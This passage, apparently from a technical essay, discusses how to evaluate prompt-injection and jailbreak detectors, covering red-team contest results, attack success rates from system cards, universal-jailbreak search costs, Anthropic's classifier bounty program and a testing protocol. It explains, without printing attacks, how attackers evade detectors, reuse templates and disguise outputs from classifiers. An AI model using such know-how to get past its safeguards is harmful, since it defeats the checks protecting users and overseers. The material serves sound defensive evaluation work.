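The text classifier's recall fell from 60.4% in the first phase to 42.5% in the second, although the classifier had not changed. An updated version's recall fell from 67.8% to 48.7%. The attacks had changed, partly because the second phase included a filter that blocked paraphrases of earlier ones. TaskTracker's recall rose, so the new attacks were not harder for every detector.

The combination of all defenses did best. In the second phase, nobody broke it when it protected GPT-4o-mini. The organizers had changed the classifier, TaskTracker, the judge, the assistant's instructions and other parts all at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The combination also has a cost. Using the first phase's thresholds, it flagged 10% of ordinary emails from Enron. If errors were independent, an assistant that summarized ten emails would meet at least one false alarm 65% of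 the time. The organizers acknowledge that this rate is too high for deployment. (They measured recall for the classifier and TaskTracker at thresholds of 0.99, which may differ from the ones they used on the Enron emails.)

The contest also gives some evidence that evading a detector weakens an attack. In the first phase, about 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 4% of undetected ones. The organizers see a trade-off between avoiding detection and controlling the model. Another likely reason for the gap is that some undetected submissions were harmless messages that contestants sent to test the defenses.

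### Contest results for newer models

The Arena contest is now a series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also mentions a three-week public contest against production agent software, not just models in simulated settings. In October, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a challenge with a $300,000 prize pool, the company's largest so far.

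Developers use the attacks from these rounds to test new models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Gray Swan removes duplicates, selects attacks that worked on several models and replays them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, uses 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table gives the chance of at least one success in the stated number of attempts.

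| Model | July set, 1 attempt | July set, 15 attempts | September set, 1 attempt | September set, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not given | Not given | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | Not given | Not given |

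Claude Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts more than doubled from July to September. The most likely reason is the newer attacks and scenarios, so the July rate probably depended partly on which attacks were used. However, the test conditions had also changed, and in September safety classifiers could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Retrying also helped attackers less than it would have if attempts were independent. At a 3.1% failure rate per attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol would then have failed at least once in 15 attempts 38% of the time, but the reported figure is 20.0%. As in the contest with Claude Opus 4.5, some cases are harder than others.

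These rates can't be compared with the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants revised their attacks while watching the model they wanted to break, whereas the benchmark behind the 0.5% replays fixed attacks developed against other models. Anthropic explains that models used in a contest usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because contestants tailored their attacks to them, so it excludes those models from its comparison. This removes an unfair disadvantage, but it also means that every score in the comparison measures how well attacks transfer between models rather than how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

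The same system card shows how much this can matter. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade then made 200 attempts per scenario against each newer model. Against Claude Fable 5.1, the best model on the contest benchmark, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.68% succeeded, with at least one success in 27 scenarios. The two models ranked in the opposite order on the contest benchmark, although the scenarios and the number of attempts also differed. Anthropic's prompt-injection detectors, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, reduced the success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 to 2.05%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 18 scenarios.

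Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 in the benchmark succeeded only five times in 7,124 runs, so a handful more successes would have noticeably changed its rate. The older model handled 23% of those runs. Comparisons with other companies' models also need caution because Gray Swan tested those models through public services that may or may not include extra safeguards.

### What distorts the rates

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a red-team contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. Dziemian and colleagues found that the most successful attack template worked with only small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and that one person had contributed all of its variants. The paper gives a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate against agents that use tools, about as narrow as 90,000 independent attempts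 would allow. But attempts that share an author and a template are far from independent, so a contest with different people could easily produce a rate outside that range.

Prizes affect where contestants spend their effort. A prize for the total number of successes encourages them to find one weakness and use it everywhere, while a prize for the first success draws them toward models that nobody has broken. The LLMail-Inject organizers noticed that teams often worked on one task for a long time and then reused the finished attack on others. This makes the task where a team developed its attack appear harder than the later ones, so the organizers report the share of teams that succeeded on each task, counting each team once. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 was added late to the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which may have raised the success rate of attacks against it, since contestants could try attacks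 that already worked on other models.

Contestants also know things that a real attacker would have to find out. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, they could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound holds only for attackers no better than the contestants. The strongest automated attacker that Kurakin and colleagues tested found injections that weaker ones missed, and a well-funded criminal group could spend more than three weeks and $40,000.

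Judges also make mistakes. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, an AI system judged each attack first, and experts from UK and US government institutes could review appeals. Contestants have reason to appeal wrongly rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones, so appeals probably correct mostly wrongful rejections. The organizers later applied a stricter judge to the successful attacks before building a benchmark from them. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a language model judge scored replies from 0 to 10, and a successful attack needed a score above 7. The organizers took that threshold from earlier contests without testing it on their own data.

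Most contests don't include a detector, which is their most important limitation for anyone choosing one. Nasr and colleagues did include detectors in their contest, but Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off the classifiers that normally protect their models. Suppose an agent has an ASR of 3% in a contest without a detector, and a detector catches 99% of attacks on a public dataset. Multiplying the two error rates to get 0.03% would be wrong, because the 99% refers to different attacks and the contestants had no reason to evade a detector that wasn't there. With the detector in place, they would look for attacks that defeat both it and the agent. The true rate could be much higher than 0.03%, or even lower if evading the detector makes attacks less effective, as LLMail-Inject suggests. Only a test of the complete system can measure it.

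### From contest to static dataset

A contest attack is adaptive only while its author can still revise it. Once an organizer saves it to a file, it becomes part of a static attack set for every later model and detector. This happened to the attacks from HackAPrompt and Mosscap, which detector developers now use as training data.

Gray Swan turned the Agent Red Teaming Challenge into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, with up to five for each combination of model and behavior. In 2025, ten attempts per behavior were enough to elicit almost every target behavior from most of the 19 models tested. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark because its models had been at or near a perfect score for several releases. Some of that improvement may be real, but the September results for Shade show that attackers could still break Claude models.

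Organizers try to slow this aging by running new rounds and limiting what they publish.

| Contest | What the public can get | What the organizers withhold or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | The design and some example scenarios | The attacks |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | The testing software and 95 attacks on one open model, Qwen | Most attacks. Developers receive those on their own models and on open models, and the UK and US government institutes receive everything |
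| LLMail-Inject | All 461,640 submissions with their outcomes, the contest software and most of the defenses | Microsoft's classifier, although its output for every submission is public |

Withholding attacks makes it harder for detector developers to train on the test attacks and keeps working attacks away from criminals. But outsiders can't check the labels, look for repeated templates or run their own detectors on the attacks without the organizer's help. Even when sharing is restricted, a developer that receives attacks on its own models can use them to train its next model.

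The attacks that do become public may also be unusually weak. Dziemian and colleagues released the 95 attacks on Qwen because none of them worked on any closed model. In their transfer tests, none of the attacks that had broken Qwen broke Claude Opus 4.5, whereas attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. According to *LLMail-Inject*, the organizers of another contest, b³, released only some of the attacks they had classed as lower-quality. A detector that catches every attack in such a collection has not been tested on the attacks that organizers found too worrying to release.

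LLMail-Inject avoids this problem by releasing everything, including about 3,000 prompts that got past the defenses and triggered the email tool. In a replay without the contest's detectors, attacks from the dataset succeeded 32% of the time on MetaSecAlign, a newer model on which attacks from older benchmarks succeeded less than 5% of the time. But full release lets developers train on the data, and one team's successive drafts can be nearly identical. The organizers therefore published anonymous team numbers and dates with the submissions, and recommend splitting the data by team and by phase to reduce leakage between training and test sets.

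## An evaluation that could support a safety claim

Contests, static test sets and samples of ordinary traffic measure different things about a detector, so a developer has to decide what to claim before choosing a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute recommends the same order in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, where the first step is to write down what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the developer has in mind and what the developer is assuming.

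| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector filters known attacks cheaply | Detection rate on public attacks that it did not train on, with its running cost | Many misses on those attacks |
| It flags fewer than 0.1% of our benign inputs | A large sample of the application's own benign inputs | A false-positive rate clearly above 0.1% |
| The system resists an attacker with budget B | Adaptive attacks on the whole system by people and programs that spend at least B | One reliable attack that costs less than B |

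Evidence for one of these claims barely supports the others. PIGuard, for example, stopped the static attack every time in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, but it also blocks most harmless tasks and often fails against an adaptive attacker.

### The protocol

The order of these steps matters, because a choice made late, such as a new threshold, invalidates the results that came before it.

1. Disclose the training data. Without it, readers can't tell whether a high score comes from familiarity with the test. Only two of the fifteen detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* had published enough for an audit. A developer who can't release the data can still name the sources, search them for the test rows and report how many turned up.

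2. Group near-copies before splitting the data. Comparing grouped and random splits shows how much of the score depends on repetition. Report both scores, with the number and sizes of the groups. In contest data, the author is often the right group. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic study, tested classifiers on about 7,000 conversations, all from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data.

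3. Hold out whole datasets, and hold out later attacks. Leaving out a dataset estimates how the detector does on an unfamiliar source. Training on attacks up to a certain date and testing on later ones estimates how quickly it ages. Report each dataset and period separately.

4. Freeze one threshold. The developer picks it on validation data, writes it down and uses it in every later test. Goehausen and Sousa apply one threshold to all 16 of their datasets, and also measure how far it is from the threshold each dataset would need for the same false-positive rate. The threshold belongs to one trained version of the detector. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best validation threshold for DeBERTa-v3 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs.

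5. Measure false alarms on the application's own benign inputs. The detector can run on live traffic without blocking anything while people read what it flags, since some flagged inputs may be real attacks. Report the false-positive rate with its interval, and break it down by type of user and task.

6. Test the full system as well as the detector. A detector's miss does no harm if the model ignores the injection, and a perfect detector does no good if the application fails to call it. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. Report attack success with and without the detector, and how many ordinary tasks the system still completes.

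7. Attack the system adaptively, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke twelve defenses. This step tests whether the earlier results survive an opponent. Report what the attacker knew, what feedback each attempt returned and how much the attacker could spend.

8. Add skilled people, who find attacks that automated searches miss. Report how many took part, their experience, their hours and their pay.

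9. Keep a private test set and refresh it. Its score shows how the detector does on attacks that its developer could not have trained on. Report who holds the set, its size and its date. When new attacks replace old ones, run the same detector on both, so that readers can separate a change in the test from a change in the detector.

10. Monitor and retest after release. A new model, tool or data source can undo any earlier result, so the report should name the version and date of each test and the changes that trigger another. Ordinary monitoring shows what a detector flags but not what it misses. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged inputs has at least a 90% chance of containing none. Developers therefore need incident reports and continuing rewards for people who find weaknesses.

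### Reporting success against effort

An attack success rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that discounts each success by an amount that grows quadratically with the number of extra steps it took. However, a defense that fails immediately in a quarter of cases could get the same score as one that always fails after a long search, and a patient attacker would much prefer to face the second.

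Another single figure is the cost per success. *TRACE* (2026) calculates it as

average spending per target / attack success rate

and divides the result by the cost for an undefended model. For example, if attackers spend an average of $2 per target and succeed on 5% of targets, each success costs $40. If a success on the undefended model costs $2, the defense has made attacks 20 times as expensive. This figure is easy to understand, but it averages over easy and hard targets. An attacker who only needs one victim will look for the easy ones.

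A curve that plots the share of targets attackers have broken against the effort spent on each target avoids both problems. Queries are a natural unit of effort for automated attackers and hours for human ones, and money allows a rough comparison of the two. Readers can then find the budget of the attacker they expect on the curve, or see that the evaluation didn't test a budget that large.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers record the number of separate searches behind such results, the rule for stopping each one, and all retries and failed calls. It also recommends a matched baseline. If an attack gets five responses per request, researchers should send the unchanged request five times as well. Otherwise they may credit the attack with successes that came from asking repeatedly. The paper also separates the judge that guides an attack from the judge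 that scores the final result. An attacker who optimizes against a judge may find the judge's mistakes instead of the defense's, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

The research organization FAR.AI reports robustness in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as techniques that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random variants, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

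| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

Expertise raised the share of variants that worked from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dollar figures therefore apply to a particular search method, and Timm and colleagues add that the figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

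On the two models that nobody broke, none of the 1,000 variants in the random search succeeded. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all variants might still work. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so about 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks. This estimate treats the 1,000 variants as a simple random sample, which is roughly right. The test also left out adaptive attacks.

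### When nobody breaks the defense

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attack would have succeeded against a weak defense. Let π be the probability, before the test, that a defense has a serious weakness, and let q be the probability that the attackers would find such a weakness if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability that the weakness exists is

π(1 − q) / (π(1 − q) + 1 − π)

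Suppose that 90% of new defenses have a serious weakness. If an afternoon of testing would find such a weakness 10% of the time (q = 0.1) and it finds nothing, the probability that the defense has one falls only to 89%. If a long campaign would find it 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and also finds nothing, the probability falls to 47%, which is still close to even odds.

Nobody knows q exactly, but developers can check that it isn't close to zero. They can have the same attackers, with the same budget, attack an undefended model and a defense with a known weakness. If the attackers fail against these too, their failure against the new defense is very weak evidence that it works. Developers can also give attackers advantages that a criminal would lack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests telling the red team exactly how the defenses work or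 loosening the defenses' thresholds, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team can.

### Rewriting "99% accurate"

deepset's result supports a claim like this:

On 116 prompts collected alongside its training data, the detector caught 59 of 60 injections (95% interval: 91.1% to 99.96%) and flagged none of 56 legitimate prompts (0% to 6.4%). These intervals treat the prompts as independent, although some are translations of others. Nobody revised the attacks in response to the finished detector.

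Suppose a company wants to use the detector with an email assistant that reads 10,000 benign emails a day. The company can tolerate ten false alarms a day and wants to withstand attackers who spend up to $1,000 on a target. It would need several further results.

- A search of the detector's training data for the emails and attacks that the company plans to test with.
- The detection rate on injections inside emails, using attacks from sources and dates that the training data doesn't cover.
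- The false-positive rate on about 20,000 of the company's own benign emails. If the detector flags no more than 12, the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 0.1%. A detector with a true rate of 0.05% would pass this test about 79% of the time.
- The assistant's attack success rate with and without the detector, and the share of ordinary tasks that it completes.
- Adaptive attacks on the whole assistant, with up to $1,000 for each scenario. To show that such attackers succeed in fewer than 5% of scenarios, the company would need 59 independent scenarios without a success.
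- The versions of the detector, the model and the tools in the test, and a date for the next one.

If a detector fails the false-alarm test, the company might not need to pay for the other tests. Zhuowen Liu left deepset's detector out of the main comparison in *Passing the Test You Trained On* because it flagged every benign excerpt from software README files.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

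Anthropic has published one of the more complete evaluations of a deployed detector. Its classifiers protect against jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which is based on a written "constitution" that sets out what is forbidden and what is allowed. Anthropic used language models to generate training examples from this constitution for two classifiers, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the model's response.

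Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could disguise a response so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. To save money, they put a very cheap probe in front of it that monitors Claude's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

For each design, they paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unprotected model. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions. The highest rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

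| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts, with 95% interval | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty program | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 0 | 0.036% |
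| Probe, then a classifier (production version) | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0 | 0.050% |

(The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which assume independent attempts.)

The production version has the lowest vulnerability rate, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that it is the most robust. If it had the same true rate as the oldest system, it would still do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the model behind the classifiers, replaced four of the eight questions and altered the rewards across the four campaigns.

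The amount of red-teaming is more impressive than the ranking. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. Assuming similar red-teamers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, the rule of three puts that rate below one per 580 hours. However, the person who found the only high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, so individual attackers can be much faster than the total suggests.

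The bound also depends on who the attackers are. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, despite 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the program found one, although Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that it took substantial effort and automated tools. A similar team might therefore break the production version.

Anthropic ran the production version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. This is far better evidence about false alarms than a test on 56 legitimate prompts. Some of the refusals may have been correct, and almost all traffic is presumably benign, so the overall false-positive rate is probably no higher than about 0.05%. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the 2025 version. But Anthropic's newer implementation of that design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement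 came before the change in architecture.

An average over all traffic shows little about how often a detector of this kind wrongly flags biologists and chemists, who are the most likely to set it off. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers they compared it with, but they give no rate for the production version. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from a research center on AI governance, recommends that developers publish false-positive rates on benign prompts and break down safeguard performance by category of biological risk. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms.

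### Official guidance and safety cases

After the statement of requirements, AISI's principles give developers four more steps. Developers describe their safeguards, including those that control access and keep the defenses up to date. They then gather evidence, reassess the safeguards regularly, and finally explain why all this is enough. AISI accepts tests on existing datasets as one kind of evidence, alongside red-teaming and automated attacks. It also recommends that third parties collect or review the evidence.

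This guidance doesn't specify how many hours of failed attacks are enough. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, is meant to answer such questions. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim is to connect test results to decisions about releasing a model.

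Experts write a set of harmful requests representing the help a novice would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer plots how many requests each person has gotten answered against the hours they spent evading the safeguards. The red-teamers have at least as much information and money as a novice would. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, because shareholders might not want to delay a release.

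Account bans need a separate test, because a red-teamer who kept losing accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their hours. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

An "uplift model" then converts hours into risk. Let p_pre(t) be a novice's chance of causing the harm after working for time t with an unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) the chance with safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests per unit of time, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards, then

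p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice who makes ten requests a week has a 4% chance of success after ten weeks, or 100 requests. If evading the safeguards for those 100 requests takes another 15 weeks, the novice reaches a 4% chance only after 25 weeks. Many would have given up by then. The expected annual damage is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer compares this figure with the risk if the assistant did not exist, and releases the assistant only if the difference is below a limit set in advance.

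Testing continues after release, because someone may publish a jailbreak that everyone can use. In one simulation with invented parameters, the risk crossed the limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared. A developer who promised to repair or restrict the assistant within one month would therefore act in time.

The inputs are the weakest part of this argument. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and many of those parameters come from expert judgment. But someone who doubts the conclusion can at least point to the specific number they dispute, such as the 15 weeks in the example above.

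The method is also hard to apply when a few requests can do serious harm, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. That rules it out for many prompt injections, since a single email can make an assistant send out a password before anyone can repair the detector. A safety case for an agent would probably have to rely more on limiting what the agent can do after an injection succeeds.

### Cost, comparability and secrecy

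Few companies can pay for 1,736 hours of red-teaming. A small team can make a narrower claim, such as that one tester with access to the detector's scores found no successful attack in 20 hours. Some useful reporting takes little extra work. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should publish an attack's success rate under every configuration they try, and notes that many already run several to choose the one they report. Vendors can spread the cost of adaptive testing across their customers, but each customer still has to measure false alarms on its own traffic.

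Adaptive tests are hard to compare because two teams rarely try the same attacks. Static sets are better for comparisons. *PIDS-Bench*, for example, publishes checksums of its files so that anyone can confirm that two detectors faced identical prompts. Researchers can make adaptive tests roughly comparable by having the same team test each defense with the same goal, access and budget, while leaving the choice of attacks open. The results can't be reproduced exactly, but a published log of queries and costs would let others check how the attackers used their budget.

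Readers of results from a private test set have to trust whoever holds it, and that may be a company that sells defenses. An outside institution can reduce this problem by checking the labels and running the tests. Dziemian and colleagues, who shared their contest data with two such institutions, also offer to run their private benchmark for others on request. The holder can also publish a checksum of the set before testing and release the set once it is out of date, so that anyone can verify that the questions did not change. When a detector runs on its vendor's servers, however, the vendor receives every private test prompt and could train on it.

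Any attack that becomes standard will also become a training target. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they used because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. An adaptive attack program can also become a training target if every developer tunes a defense until that program fails. Evaluators can make this harder by changing the attackers regularly and defining success by the harm rather than the technique. In the example safety case, the developer trains on red-team prompts only as part of the routine repairs it would make for any attack found after release, so the defense doesn't become unusually good against its own testers.

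### A cheap minimum

A team that buys a detector and can't retrain it has to skip grouped splits and leave-one-dataset-out tests. It can still do the following:

- Write down the claim and freeze the threshold.
- Run the detector on a few thousand of the application's own benign inputs.
- Test it on one public attack set that is newer than its training data.
- Put a small number of injections through the whole application.
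- Give someone who didn't build the system a few days to break it, and log the hours and attempts.

Evaluators short of money should not cut the days of attack first, because they are the only test that involves an opponent.

Static sets still work well as regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to check that nothing has broken. Both versions of the detector run on the same rows, so a developer can look at the rows where their answers differ. If an update makes the detector miss 15 attacks that it used to catch and catch no new ones, something has probably gone wrong, even if the set is too small to estimate the detection rate precisely.

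Static attack datasets are also good for rejecting weak detectors. In FAR.AI's minimum standard for AI companies, failing a test of static attacks means a model lacks defenses that its competitors already use, but a model that passes may still be insecure. Zhuowen Liu likewise treats detection rates on static attacks as upper bounds. If a detector catches only 60% of a public list, a company can usually reject it without paying anyone to attack it. Someone should first read a sample of the misses, in case the list labels harmless requests as attacks.
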